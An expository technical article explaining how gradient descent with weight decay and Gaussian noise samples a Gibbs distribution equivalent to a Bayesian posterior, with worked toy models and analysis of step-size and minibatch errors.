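# Predicting the outputs of neural networks trained with weight decay and Gaussian noise

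## Background on networks, weight decay and Bayesian posteriors

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. The theory is unusually complete for a version of training in which every step also shrinks all the weights slightly (weight decay) and adds a little random noise to each of them. If the steps are small and training goes on for long enough, the weights no longer depend on where they started and behave like random draws from a known probability distribution. That distribution determines how likely each possible output is, so one can calculate the network's average output for a new input without training a network, in some cases with pen and paper.

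The average is a sensible target because individual training runs give different predictions. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) took image networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs, replaced the last layer of each with a randomly initialized one, and trained them further on medical images. They trained fifty models for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the last layer's initial weights. Only two of the models differed significantly from the most accurate one in their group. Yet the share of cases on which the fifty models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood-cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

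Training runs can diverge even without different random initializations. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but the same change later in training was not.

Predictions averaged over many training runs are steadier than those from single runs. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies ensembles, which are groups of equally accurate models whose predictions are averaged. Two small ensembles from the same training procedure can still disagree, but as an ensemble grows, its prediction approaches the expected prediction over all the models the procedure could have produced. This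 follows from the law of large numbers and holds for any training method. Predicting the average before training the models requires a formula for the distribution of trained networks, and the injected noise makes such a formula available.

### The training rule

Write f(x, w) for the output of a network with input x and weights w. A network with one hidden layer has the form

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x).

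Each of the N neurons in the hidden layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights wᵢ, adds up the products and applies a fixed function φ to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results, with weights aᵢ. The number N is the network's width. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, width means the number of channels.

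Training needs examples, which are pairs of an input x and a target output y, and a loss that measures how badly the network fits them. The loss L used here is the sum of the squared errors (y − f(x, w))² over all the examples. Some texts, including *Lecture notes* by Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), put a factor ½ in front of the sum, so their formulas for the noise differ from the ones below by a factor of two.

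Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each step moves every weight a short distance against its slope. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training examples at each step, while most practical training uses a small random batch.

With weight decay and noise, the full rule is

w_{t+1} − w_t = −η(γw_t + ∇L(w_t)) + √(2Tη)·ξ_t.

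Here w_t is the vector of all the weights after t steps. The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far the weights move in one step. The weight decay γ sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero. This pull has the same effect as adding (γ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, because the gradient of that term is γw. The vector ξ_t contains one independent Gaussian random number for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1, and new values are drawn at each step. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise, and at T = 0 the rule reduces to gradient descent with weight decay.

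In each step, the pull is proportional to η and the noise to √η. Over 1/η steps, the pulls add up to a movement that hardly depends on η. The noise in each step has variance 2Tη, and the variances of independent random numbers add, so the total noise variance over these steps is (1/η)·2Tη = 2T for any step size. Halving η and doubling the number of steps therefore leaves the process almost unchanged. As η goes to zero, the process approaches a continuous random motion called Langevin dynamics.

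### Two small models

Two models are small enough to work through by hand. The first, f(x) = wx, has one weight and one training example, x = 1, y = 1, with γ = 1 and T = 0.4. Its loss is (1 − w)², and weight decay adds w²/2. At w = 0 with η = 0.01, the gradient is −2, so the gradient moves the weight up by 0.02 in one step. The noise in that step has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.4 × 0.01), or about 0.09, more than four times as much, so the gradient's effect shows only over many steps. Without noise, the weight would settle at w = 2/3, where the upward push from the loss, 2(1 − w), equals the downward push from weight decay, w. Weight decay therefore keeps the network's output at x = 1 a third below the label.

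The two-weight model, f(x) = uvx, has the same settings and trains on y = 1 or y = 2. It is the smallest network with a hidden layer. That layer is one neuron with an incoming weight u, an outgoing weight v, and no φ between them. The output is linear in x but not in the weights. The weights u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 give the same function, so the loss has two separate valleys. At u = v = 0 the gradient vanishes, so noiseless training that starts there stays there.

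The output also depends on the label differently than in the one-weight model. Setting the gradient to zero gives a resting output at x = 1 of uv = y − ½, so doubling the label from 1 to 2 triples the output from 0.5 to 1.5. In the one-weight model, the output only doubles, from 2/3 to 4/3. These are the resting outputs without noise. Calculating the average outputs at T = 0.4 requires the probability distribution.

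### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics describes the same situation in different terms. It treats the weights as unknown quantities and assigns them a probability distribution before any data arrive, the prior. A usual choice makes every weight an independent Gaussian number with mean zero. One then assumes that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the output noise. The probability of the observed labels, given the weights, is the likelihood, and for the squared-error loss it is proportional to exp(−L/2σ²). Bayes' rule combines the two:

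p(w | data) = p(data | w) · p(w) / p(data).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data. The denominator does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

The one-weight model's training settings correspond to a prior variance of 0.4 and an output noise variance of 0.2. The prior density is higher at w = 0 than at w = 1 by a factor of exp(1/0.8), about 3.5. The likelihood is higher at w = 1, where the network fits the label exactly, by a factor of exp(1/0.4), about 12. The posterior density is proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood, so it is about 3.5 times higher at w = 1 than at w = 0.

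The negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant, a weight-decay term (the sum of squared weights over twice the prior variance) plus the scaled loss L/(2σ²). Gradient descent with weight decay therefore searches for the most probable set of weights. With added noise of the right size, training instead explores the whole posterior, spending more time where the probability is higher.

A network with a posterior distribution over its weights is a Bayesian neural network. Its prediction is the posterior mean, which is the average output of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the quantity to compare with trained networks. Helias and colleagues describe the posterior as an ensemble of trained networks, which can be collected in practice by training several networks from different starting points, or by training one and recording it at different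 times after it has reached equilibrium. The spread of the outputs then measures how uncertain the prediction is. They also note that the approach describes only the state in which training settles, so it can't capture effects of the path training takes, such as the order in which a network receives its examples.

The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance of a network's outputs at inputs x and x′, which measures how strongly they vary together when the weights are random. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian; its mean and kernel determine it completely. For example, if the weight w in the one-weight model is Gaussian with variance 0.4, then f(x) = wx is a Gaussian process with kernel 0.4·x·x′, so the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 have covariance 0.8.

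The two-weight model is not a Gaussian process, because the product of two independent Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. A sum of many such products, suitably scaled, is nearly Gaussian. This makes very wide networks easier to analyze than narrow ones and leads to Gaussian process regression.

### From sampling weights to predicting outputs

In the early 1990s, Radford Neal argued that searching for one best set of weights invites overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training data. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* proposed averaging predictions over the posterior distribution of the weights instead. Neal sampled from the posterior by simulating a physical system whose equilibrium distribution is the posterior. The weights move under the gradient with momentum, and random kicks change the momentum. Without the kicks, the procedure is ordinary full-batch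 training with momentum.

Neal's test problem was to predict the position of a robot arm from two joint angles, with 200 training cases and 16 hidden neurons. A run took 500,000 gradient evaluations, about four hours on the machine of the time. Neal discarded the first half and averaged the outputs of 250 networks from the second. The averaged output had a squared error of 0.00559 on test cases, slightly better than the best result of conventional training. The run also needed no separate validation data to decide when to stop or how strong the weight decay should be. Most of the runs included a correction for the error that finite steps introduce. Runs without the correction, which the training rule above also omits, gave comparable results at the same step size but were unstable at a larger one.

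Neal's thesis, published in 1996 as the book *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, examines what a prior over weights implies about the functions a network computes. For suitable priors, the resulting prior over functions converges to a sensible limit as the network grows, and in some cases that limit is a Gaussian process. Williams built on this result, which covers a large class of networks, in *Computing with infinite networks*.

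Computing the gradient on all the data at every step takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) keeps the injected noise but computes the gradient on small batches. Its rule has a noise variance of ε and a matching gradient step. With the full dataset and ε = 2Tη, it is the training rule above. Welling and Teh shrink ε over time. Early on, the randomness of the batches dominates and the method acts as an ordinary optimiser. Later, the injected noise dominates and the method samples from the posterior. In one test the method recovered a posterior with two peaks, and in another it fitted a classifier to data from a set of 32,561 observations, in batches of ten. None of the three test models was a multilayer network.

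Neal, and Welling and Teh, used training-like dynamics to compute a Bayesian average. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues did the reverse in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (preprint 2020; *Physical Review E*, December 2021), using the Bayesian average to predict the result of training. They returned to full-batch gradients and used exactly the rule given above. To their knowledge, no earlier work on the Bayesian interpretation of gradient descent had compared the outputs of trained networks with analytical predictions.

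In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer learned a quadratic function from too few examples to determine it. The number of examples was deliberately small because, with plenty of them, any reasonable method would come close to the true function, and agreement between theory and network would be little evidence for the theory. The network's output at a test point kept fluctuating, but its average over time was much closer to the theory's prediction than to the true value.

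Recent papers still use this set-up. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) equates the same full-batch rule with a Bayesian posterior for networks with one hidden layer. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) applies the correspondence to attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different positions in a text.

The training rule, with settings η, γ and T, leads to a distribution over weights when the steps are small and training is long. This is the Gibbs distribution, which is also the posterior of a Bayesian neural network. How well this holds depends on how small the steps are and how long the run is. Each set of weights computes one function, so the distribution over weights implies a distribution over outputs, and the mean of that distribution at a new input is the prediction. Going from the weights to the prediction is exact in principle,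 but it requires an integral over every weight in the network, which has a simple closed form only in special cases such as the one-weight model and networks of infinite width.

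## How noisy gradient descent comes to sample a Gibbs distribution

Adding the weight-decay term to the loss gives a single function,

U(w) = (γ/2)‖w‖² + L(w),

and in terms of U the training rule is

w_{t+1} − w_t = −η∇U(w_t) + √(2Tη)·ξ_t.

In physics, the same rule describes a particle moving on a landscape of height U while molecules of a surrounding fluid knock it about. Paul Langevin described this motion in 1908, and U is still called the energy and T the temperature. The particle rolls downhill, the collisions push it back up, and after a long time its position follows the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−U/T). This can be derived by turning the training rule into an equation for the distribution of many noisy paths, then solving for the distribution that no longer changes.

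### The limit of small steps

Let s = ηt be the training time, so that one unit of time takes 1/η steps. The total noise in a unit of time is the same for every η only because the noise in each step is proportional to √η. If it were proportional to η, like the gradient step, then with T = 0.4 and η = 0.01 each step would add noise of variance 2Tη² = 0.00008, and the 100 steps in a unit of time would add 0.008. Halving η would halve this total, so the noise would disappear as η goes to 0. If the noise were instead the same size at every η, with a variance of 0.8 per step, it would add up to 80 per unit of time at η = 0.01, and the total would grow without bound as η shrinks.

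The limit is the Langevin equation,

dw/ds = −∇U(w) + √(2T)·ξ(s),

where ξ(s) is white noise, a random force with mean zero whose values at different times are independent. The left-hand side looks like a velocity, but the path doesn't have one. In the one-weight model at w = 0, during a time of 0.0001, the gradient moves the weight by 0.0002 and the noise typically moves it by about 0.009. Over shorter times the ratio is larger still. The path is continuous but too jagged to have a slope. Helias and colleagues therefore define such an equation as the limit of a rule with discrete steps, which is the safest way to read it.

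### The Fokker–Planck equation

Although the path of a single noisy training run is unpredictable, we can predict how the weights are distributed across many runs. Let p(w, s) be the density of the weights at time s across a very large number of runs, each with its own noise. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how this density changes over time.

Take a single weight and any smooth function g(w). One training step changes the weight by δ = −U′(w)η + √(2Tη)·ξ, where U′ is the slope of U, and it changes g by approximately g′δ + ½g″δ². Now average over the noise. The average of δ is −U′η, because ξ has mean zero. The average of δ² is 2Tη plus a term of order η², which is negligible for small steps, as are all the higher powers of δ. Dividing by η gives

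d⟨g⟩/ds = ⟨−U′g′ + Tg″⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over all the runs. The second derivative survives only because the noise is of order √η, which makes its square as large as the gradient step.

Both averages are integrals over p. Integrating by parts moves the derivatives from g to p, and the boundary terms vanish because p fades out at very large weights. Since the result holds for every g, the densities themselves must satisfy

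∂p/∂s = ∂(U′p)/∂w + T·∂²p/∂w².

The first term is the drift, which moves the runs downhill, and the second is diffusion, which spreads them out. Helias and colleagues give a longer derivation of the same equation. They start from the fact that a weight's next position depends only on its present one, and show that the equation is exact for Gaussian white noise.

### The distribution with no current

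Runs don't appear or vanish; they only move. The equation expresses this if one writes it as

∂p/∂s = −∂J/∂w, with J = −U′p − T·∂p/∂w.

J is the probability current, the net rate at which runs cross the point w from left to right. The term with U′ describes flow downhill, and the term with T describes flow from crowded to sparse regions.

If p no longer changes, J must have the same value everywhere. Far from the origin there are almost no runs, so the current there is zero, and it must then be zero everywhere. Setting J = 0 gives T·∂p/∂w = −U′p, or equivalently d(ln p)/dw = −U′/T. Integrating gives

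p(w) = exp(−U(w)/T)/Z,

where the constant Z makes the total probability one. This is the Gibbs distribution.

With many weights, each weight wᵢ has its own current, Jᵢ = −(∂U/∂wᵢ)p − T·∂p/∂wᵢ. Setting p proportional to exp(−U/T) makes the two terms cancel for every i, whatever the shape of U. Physicists call this detailed balance. It means that equally many runs move in each direction between any two neighbouring points. A constant density doesn't require this, because in several dimensions runs could circulate around a loop forever without changing the density anywhere. That doesn't happen here because the drift is the gradient of a single function and the noise is equally strong in all directions.

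So far, the argument shows only that runs with this distribution keep it. To see that no other distribution can last, consider the free energy F = ⟨U⟩ + T⟨ln p⟩, the average energy minus T times the entropy. Under the Fokker–Planck equation it changes at the rate

dF/ds = −∫ ‖J‖²/p dw,

which is negative unless the current is zero everywhere. The density can therefore stop changing only at the Gibbs distribution. How long that takes depends on the landscape, and it can be very long.

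In the two-weight model, the formula gives a density with two equal peaks, at u = v = √(y − ½) and at the same point with both signs reversed. The density at each peak is 1.9 times the density at the origin for y = 1 and about 280 times for y = 2. With noise, training no longer gets stuck at the origin and, in the long run, spends less time near it than near either peak.

### The Gibbs distribution as a posterior

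The exponent −U/T is a sum, so the density is a product:

exp(−U/T) = exp(−γ‖w‖²/(2T)) · exp(−L/T).

The first factor is a Gaussian prior whose variance for each weight is

σ_w² = T/γ.

For a summed squared error, the second factor is the likelihood exp(−L/(2σ²)) with output noise

σ² = T/2.

The Gibbs distribution is thus exactly a prior times a likelihood, divided by a constant, as in Bayes' rule.

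The prior here is the distribution that training would reach with no data, when only weight decay and noise act on the weights. It is not the distribution from which training starts. The Gibbs distribution doesn't depend on the starting point, so training could begin with all the weights at zero.

These formulas can also be used in reverse, to choose a temperature when the label noise is known. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) does this for networks with a quadratic activation. Its regulariser already matches the prior, and it sets the temperature proportional to the label-noise variance, so that long Langevin training samples the Bayes-optimal posterior. For a summed squared error, the equivalent choice is T = 2σ². If the true label-noise variance differs from T/2, training still samples a posterior, but one that assumes the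 wrong noise variance.

### The one-weight model's posterior

In the one-weight model, the energy is U = (1 − w)² + w²/2, and its slope is U′ = 3w − 2. Completing the square gives U = (3/2)(w − 2/3)² plus a constant. With T = 0.4, the Gibbs density is

p(w) ∝ exp(−(w − 2/3)²/(2 × 0.4/3)),

a Gaussian with mean 2/3 and variance 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

The Bayesian calculation gives the same result. The prior variance is T/γ = 0.4 and the output noise variance is T/2 = 0.2. For Gaussians, inverse variances add, so the posterior inverse variance is 1/0.4 + 1/0.2 = 7.5 and the posterior variance is 1/7.5, about 0.133. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean, 0, and the label, 1, weighted by the inverse variances: (2.5 × 0 + 5 × 1)/7.5 = 2/3.

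We can confirm the variance a third way with the equation for averages. Applied to the squared distance from the mean, it gives dv/ds = −6v + 0.8, where v is the variance. The slope of U reduces v at the rate 6v and the noise increases it at the rate 0.8, so the two balance at v = 0.8/6.

The standard deviation is about 0.37. At a random moment late in training, the weight is therefore above the label's value of 1 about 18% of the time and negative about 3% of the time. The average weight is 2/3, where training without noise settles, because U is a parabola. With other shapes of U, the average generally differs from the weight that minimizes U.

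### Changing the temperature and the weight decay

Weight decay affects only the prior, while temperature affects both the prior and the output noise. In the one-weight model, doubling each has these effects:

| T | γ | Prior variance T/γ | Output noise T/2 | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.267 |
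| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Raising T alone weakens the prior and the data equally, so the mean doesn't change and the spread doubles. Raising γ alone tightens the prior and moves the mean towards zero. To change the output noise without changing the prior, one has to scale T and γ by the same factor, as in the last row.

The mean is independent of T only because the output is linear in the weight. In the two-weight model, the prior variance of the output at x = 1 is (T/γ)², the product of the variances of u and v. Doubling T quadruples this prior variance but only doubles the variance of the output noise, so the relative weight of the prior and the data changes.

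Some papers make the weight decay proportional to temperature in the training rule. *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (2024) writes the decay as Tλ, so the prior variance is 1/λ at every temperature. Whether the decay scales with T matters most at low temperatures. In the one-weight model with γ fixed at 1, lowering T to 0.01 leaves the mean at 0.667 and concentrates the distribution around it. If γ falls along with T, so that the prior variance stays at 0.4, the mean rises to 0.988, because the output noise disappears and the network must fit its label. In the first limit, the distribution concentrates at the lowest point of U, while in the second it becomes the prior restricted to weights that fit the training data. Papers that report results "at zero temperature" can mean either limit, depending on the decay term. *A statistical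 mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022), for instance, uses T = 0.001 to approximate zero temperature, and its networks classify all their training examples correctly.

The strength of the prior can be tuned like any other training setting. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) varies λ for the last layer of networks with one hidden layer, at T = 0.1, on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). A larger λ, which narrows the prior, consistently improved predictions on new images across the widths tested.

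### Wider layers need stronger weight decay

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a sum of N terms, aᵢφ(wᵢ·x). Under the prior, the terms are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so the variance of the output is N times the variance of one term. If the prior variance of each aᵢ doesn't change with N, a network with 1,000 neurons has ten times the prior output variance of one with 100. Comparing the two would then mix the effect of width with the effect of a prior that allows much larger outputs.

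The output variance stays fixed as N grows only if the prior variance of each aᵢ shrinks as 1/N. This prior variance is T/γ, so at fixed T the last layer's decay γ has to grow in proportion to N. With T = 0.4 and a total variance of 1 for the N output weights, the decay is 40 at N = 100 and 400 at N = 1,000. In deeper networks, the decay of each layer grows with the width of the layer feeding it. Naveh and colleagues scale γ instead of lowering T, which would also shrink the variances but would change the output noise. In their experiment with a quadratic target, the first layer had 16 inputs at every N and kept a decay of 0.05, while the decay of the last layer grew with N.

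The same derivation works if layers have different weight decays. The weight-decay part of U becomes a sum with one γ for each layer, and each layer's prior variance is the shared temperature T divided by that layer's γ.

### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers describe this process in different notations. Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, add noise 2σ√η·ξ in each step, so T = 2σ². With a summed squared error, their σ² is the variance of the output noise. Helias and colleagues give the noise a variance of D per unit of time. They loosely call D the temperature, but their equilibrium density is proportional to exp(−2U/D), so T = D/2. Others use the inverse temperature β = 1/T. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, do this and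 write the decay as Λ/β, so Λ is the inverse of the prior variance.

| Source | Noise in a step of size η | T | Prior variance | Squared-error loss | Output noise per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveh and colleagues | √(2Tη)·ξ | T | T/γ | sum | T/2 |
| Naveh and Ringel | 2σ√η·ξ | 2σ² | 2σ²/γ | sum | σ² |
| Helias and colleagues | √(Dη)·ξ | D/2 | D/(2γ) | half the sum | D/2 |
| *A simple mean field model of feature learning* | √(2Tη)·ξ | T | T/γ | mean over P examples | PT/2 |
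| Tsipory and colleagues | √(2η/β)·ξ | 1/β | 1/Λ | half the mean over n examples | n/β |

It is easy to overlook whether the loss is a sum or a mean. Most software uses a mean by default, which divides the data's part of U by the number of examples n and makes the variance of the output noise nT/2 instead of T/2. With T = 0.4 and the 110 training examples of the quadratic experiment, the variance is 0.2 for a sum and 22 for a mean, so with a mean the labels would barely affect the network's outputs. Dividing both T and γ by n restores the original distribution, because it leaves U/T unchanged. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* defines κ² = T/2 as the noise variance, but its likelihood keeps a factor 1/P in the exponent, where P is the number of examples, so the variance for a single label is P times larger. Under a mean loss with fixed T, adding examples doesn't increase the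 total weight of the data relative to the prior.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) uses another convention, in which U is the negative logarithm of the posterior. Langevin training therefore yields the Bayes posterior at T = 1 and a distorted version of it at any other temperature. The paper also simulates a version with momentum, where γ is the friction, not the weight decay. Every positive friction gives the same equilibrium distribution, and its value affects only the speed of convergence.

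### What the derivation assumes

The gradient must come from the full dataset, so that the drift is the slope of one fixed function U. The noise must have the same strength in every direction and for every value of the weights, and be independent from step to step. Noise from random minibatches generally meets none of these conditions.

A case with one weight shows why the noise must not depend on the weights. If the temperature T(w) varies with the weight, and the noise in each step depends on the weight at the start of that step, the current is −U′p − ∂(T(w)p)/∂w. On a flat landscape, where U′ = 0, the current is zero only if p is proportional to 1/T(w). The runs therefore collect where the noise is weak, whereas a Gibbs distribution on a flat landscape would be uniform. The result also depends on whether one evaluates the noise strength at the start or the middle of each step, which makes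 no difference when the strength is constant.

The density also has to be normalisable, meaning that the integral of exp(−U/T) over all weights must be finite. Tsipory and colleagues note that weight decay guarantees this for any loss that is never negative, because exp(−L/T) is then at most 1 and the integral can't exceed that of the Gaussian prior. Without weight decay the integral can be infinite, as in the two-weight model, where the density would be constant along the curve uv = y. Tsipory and colleagues add that having a stationary density doesn't by itself stop the weights from running off to infinity in a finite time. They prove that this doesn't happen in their setting, for a loss with continuous second derivatives. ReLU networks don't meet that condition because ReLU has a kink at zero, though Naveh and colleagues used them in their experiments.

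The requirement of equal noise in every direction is looser than it looks. Suppose the noise has a fixed covariance matrix Σ, so that some weights receive more of it than others, or the noise in different weights is correlated. Tsipory and colleagues point out that the Gibbs distribution remains stationary if one multiplies the whole gradient of U, including weight decay, by the same matrix:

dw/ds = −Σ∇U(w) + √(2T)·Σ^{1/2}ξ(s).

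The current is now −Σ(p∇U + T∇p). The expression in brackets is zero for p ∝ exp(−U/T), so the current is zero for any Σ. In the one-weight model, setting Σ = 4 multiplies both the pull and the noise variance by four, and the variance of the weight still settles at 0.133. If only the noise variance were multiplied by four, the weight's variance would settle at 0.533, as if T were 1.6.

A diagonal Σ gives each weight its own step size and matching noise. This is useful in wide networks, where the last layer's large decay forces small steps but the other layers could take larger ones. Each layer can have its own η without changing the posterior, as long as its noise has variance 2Tη with that same η.

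## Errors from step size, minibatches and finite training time

The Gibbs distribution describes an ideal run with infinitely small steps, exact gradients and unlimited time. Real runs take finite steps for a limited time, and most estimate the gradient from part of the data. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) splits the error of a sampled prediction into a discretisation error from the step size, an initialisation error from a run that hasn't settled, and a Monte Carlo error from averaging too few samples. Minibatches add an error that behaves much like the one from the step size.

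### Step size

In the one-weight model, the error from finite steps has an exact formula. Let d = w − 2/3 be the distance of the weight from its mean. The slope of U is 3d, so one training step gives

d_{t+1} = (1 − 3η)d_t + √(0.8η)·ξ_t.

The new noise is independent of d_t, so the variances add. Once the variance has settled at a value v, it satisfies v = (1 − 3η)²v + 0.8η, and therefore

v = 0.133/(1 − 1.5η).

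Langevin dynamics gives a variance of 0.133. At η = 0.01 the variance is 1.5% too large, and at η = 0.1 it is 18% too large. At η = 2/3 it diverges, because each step carries the weight past the minimum to the same distance on the other side, and the noise accumulates without limit. The mean converges to the exact value of 2/3 for every η below 2/3, because each step multiplies its distance from that value by 1 − 3η.

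If the curvature of U is k instead of 3, the variance is (T/k)/(1 − ηk/2) and the step size limit is η = 2/k. The direction in which U curves most sharply therefore sets the largest usable step size.

For an energy of any shape, one can expand the update to second order in η. To leading order, training then samples a density proportional to exp(−Ũ/T), with

Ũ = U − (η/4)‖∇U‖² + (ηT/2)ΔU,

where ΔU is the sum of the second derivatives of U with respect to each weight. In the one-weight model, the middle term flattens the parabola by the factor 1 − 1.5η and the last term is a constant. In a network the last term varies with the weights, so the average output generally shifts too, by an amount proportional to η.

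*Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states that noisy full-batch training reaches the same equilibrium as the Langevin equation if the learning rate is small enough and the gradient is globally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. The one-weight model meets the Lipschitz condition, yet its variance is wrong at every positive η, so the claim is best read as holding in the limit η → 0. The two-weight model violates the condition because its gradient grows like the cube of the weights. If u and v both exceed about 10 at η = 0.01 and y = 1, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. Noise at T = 0.4 will essentially never push the weights that far, so the violation doesn't matter in practice at that temperature.

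Naveh and colleagues repeated their runs at different step sizes η. For networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation, the results at η = 0.001 and η = 0.0005 agreed within statistical error. At η = 0.003, networks with 1,000 or more neurons oscillated strongly and became unstable. Convolutional networks with more channels also needed smaller steps, and the researchers suspect that the large weight decay of wide networks is the cause.

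The curvature formula makes this plausible. A last-layer decay of 400, as in the earlier example with 1,000 neurons, already limits η to 0.005, and the loss adds more curvature. If the loss added none, this decay would make the variance of an output weight 25% too large at η = 0.001 and 11% too large at η = 0.0005. With a bias of that size, results at the two smaller step sizes should differ, so their agreement is a meaningful check.

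One study compared step sizes of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0005 for a convolutional network with 48 channels and found good convergence at 0.001. It then used 0.0005 for networks of up to 48 channels and 0.00025 for wider ones, to keep the discretisation error well below the finite-width effect predicted by its theory. That effect shrinks as the network grows, so wider networks need smaller steps for precision as well as stability.

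### The Metropolis correction

An accept-or-reject test can remove the discretisation error completely. After each step, or each short sequence of steps, the sampler compares the probability of the new weights with that of the old ones. It accepts the new weights with a probability chosen to make the Gibbs distribution exactly stationary, and otherwise keeps the old weights and counts them again. In the version with momentum, exact motion would conserve the total energy, so the acceptance probability depends on how much energy the finite steps have added. Neal used this correction in most runs.

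The accept-reject correction takes more computation in large networks. Sommer and colleagues explain that each weight contributes a small energy error, so the squared error of the total grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the acceptance rate falls exponentially with it. Keeping the acceptance rate constant requires smaller steps as the network grows, which slows the sampler. Acceptance can also collapse if a run starts far from the stationary distribution. Without the correction, the discretisation error drops quickly as the step shrinks, and a modest reduction in step size makes it negligible next to the other errors.

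Their sampler therefore omits the correction. It moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient and noise change only its direction. The runs start from networks already trained with an ordinary optimiser, so they don't get stuck in regions of low probability. The sampler adjusts its step size until the variation in energy error per weight reaches a chosen level. It was up to ten times faster than a widely used corrected sampler, with equal or better predictions. Those predictions don't prove that it samples correctly, though, since a slightly wrong distribution can also predict well.

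### Noise from minibatches

Minibatches add random error to the gradient, as we can see by adding a second example, x = 2 and y = 2, to the one-weight model. The loss becomes (1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)², and its gradient is 10(w − 1). A minibatch of one example estimates this gradient by doubling that example's gradient, which gives 4(w − 1) for x = 1 and 16(w − 1) for x = 2. The estimate is right on average, but each time it is off by 6(w − 1), with a random sign.

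Naveh and colleagues point out three ways in which minibatch noise differs from injected noise. First, it depends on the weight. At w = 0 and η = 0.01, it adds a variance of 0.0036 to the step, compared with 0.008 from the injected noise, and at w = 1 it adds nothing. Second, it has a preferred direction in larger models. In the two-weight model, the gradient for any example is a multiple of (v, u), so minibatches disturb the weights only along that line. Third, it is correlated in time. Training usually goes through all the examples once before repeating any, so a batch with x = 1 must be followed by one with x = 2, and the two errors nearly cancel.

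With a fixed step size, minibatch training settles into a distribution that differs from the Gibbs distribution. In the two-example model with γ = 1 and T = 0.4, the correct variance of the weight is 0.4/11, or about 0.036. At η = 0.01, the variance is 6% too large with full-batch training and 8% too large with randomly drawn single examples. At η = 0.05, the errors are 38% and 58%, respectively.

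The error disappears if the steps shrink over time, because the variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to η² and so shrinks faster than that of the injected noise, which is proportional to η. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conditions that the steps must go to zero, their sum must be infinite, and the sum of their squares must be finite. The infinite sum gives the run unlimited training time, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated error. The paper's own schedule makes the step after t updates proportional to (1 + t)^(−0.55), which satisfies all three conditions.

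The drawback of this schedule is slow exploration, because a million steps cover only as much training time as about 1,100 steps of the initial size.

Other methods reduce these errors at a given step size. In the lattice method of Mensch and colleagues, every weight moves up or down by the same fixed amount at each step, and the gradient affects only the probability of each direction. An unusually large minibatch error therefore can't cause a large jump. They prove that the error in the covariance of the updates is never larger than in Welling and Teh's method. In a regression problem with 50 weights, Welling and Teh's method became unstable as the step size grew, while the lattice method stayed stable for all batch sizes. The lattice method's probabilities are valid only while the product of step size and gradient stays within bounds, so the code clips large values, which can introduce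 bias.

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the error from minibatches by changing the order of the batches. Their sampler goes through a random partition of the data, then through the same batches in reverse, so that the leading errors cancel. With momentum and exact gradients, a good sampler has a bias proportional to the square of the step size. Random minibatches make the bias proportional to the step size itself, and the symmetric order makes it proportional to the square again. The proof assumes an energy with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have, and the experiments explore the neighbourhoods of individual minima. Exact gradients help the plain training rule less, because its bias is proportional to the step size even without minibatches.

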